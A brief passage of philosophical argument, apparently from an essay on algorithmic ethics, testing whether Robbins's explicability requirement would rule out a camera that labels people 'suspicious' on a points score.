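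To exclude the detector, Robbins would have to require that the people who adopt a rule know which considerations it uses and can defend the weight it gives each one. The ban would then depend on how well those people understand the rule, and a camera could still label someone "suspicious" as long as everyone knew the word meant six points.
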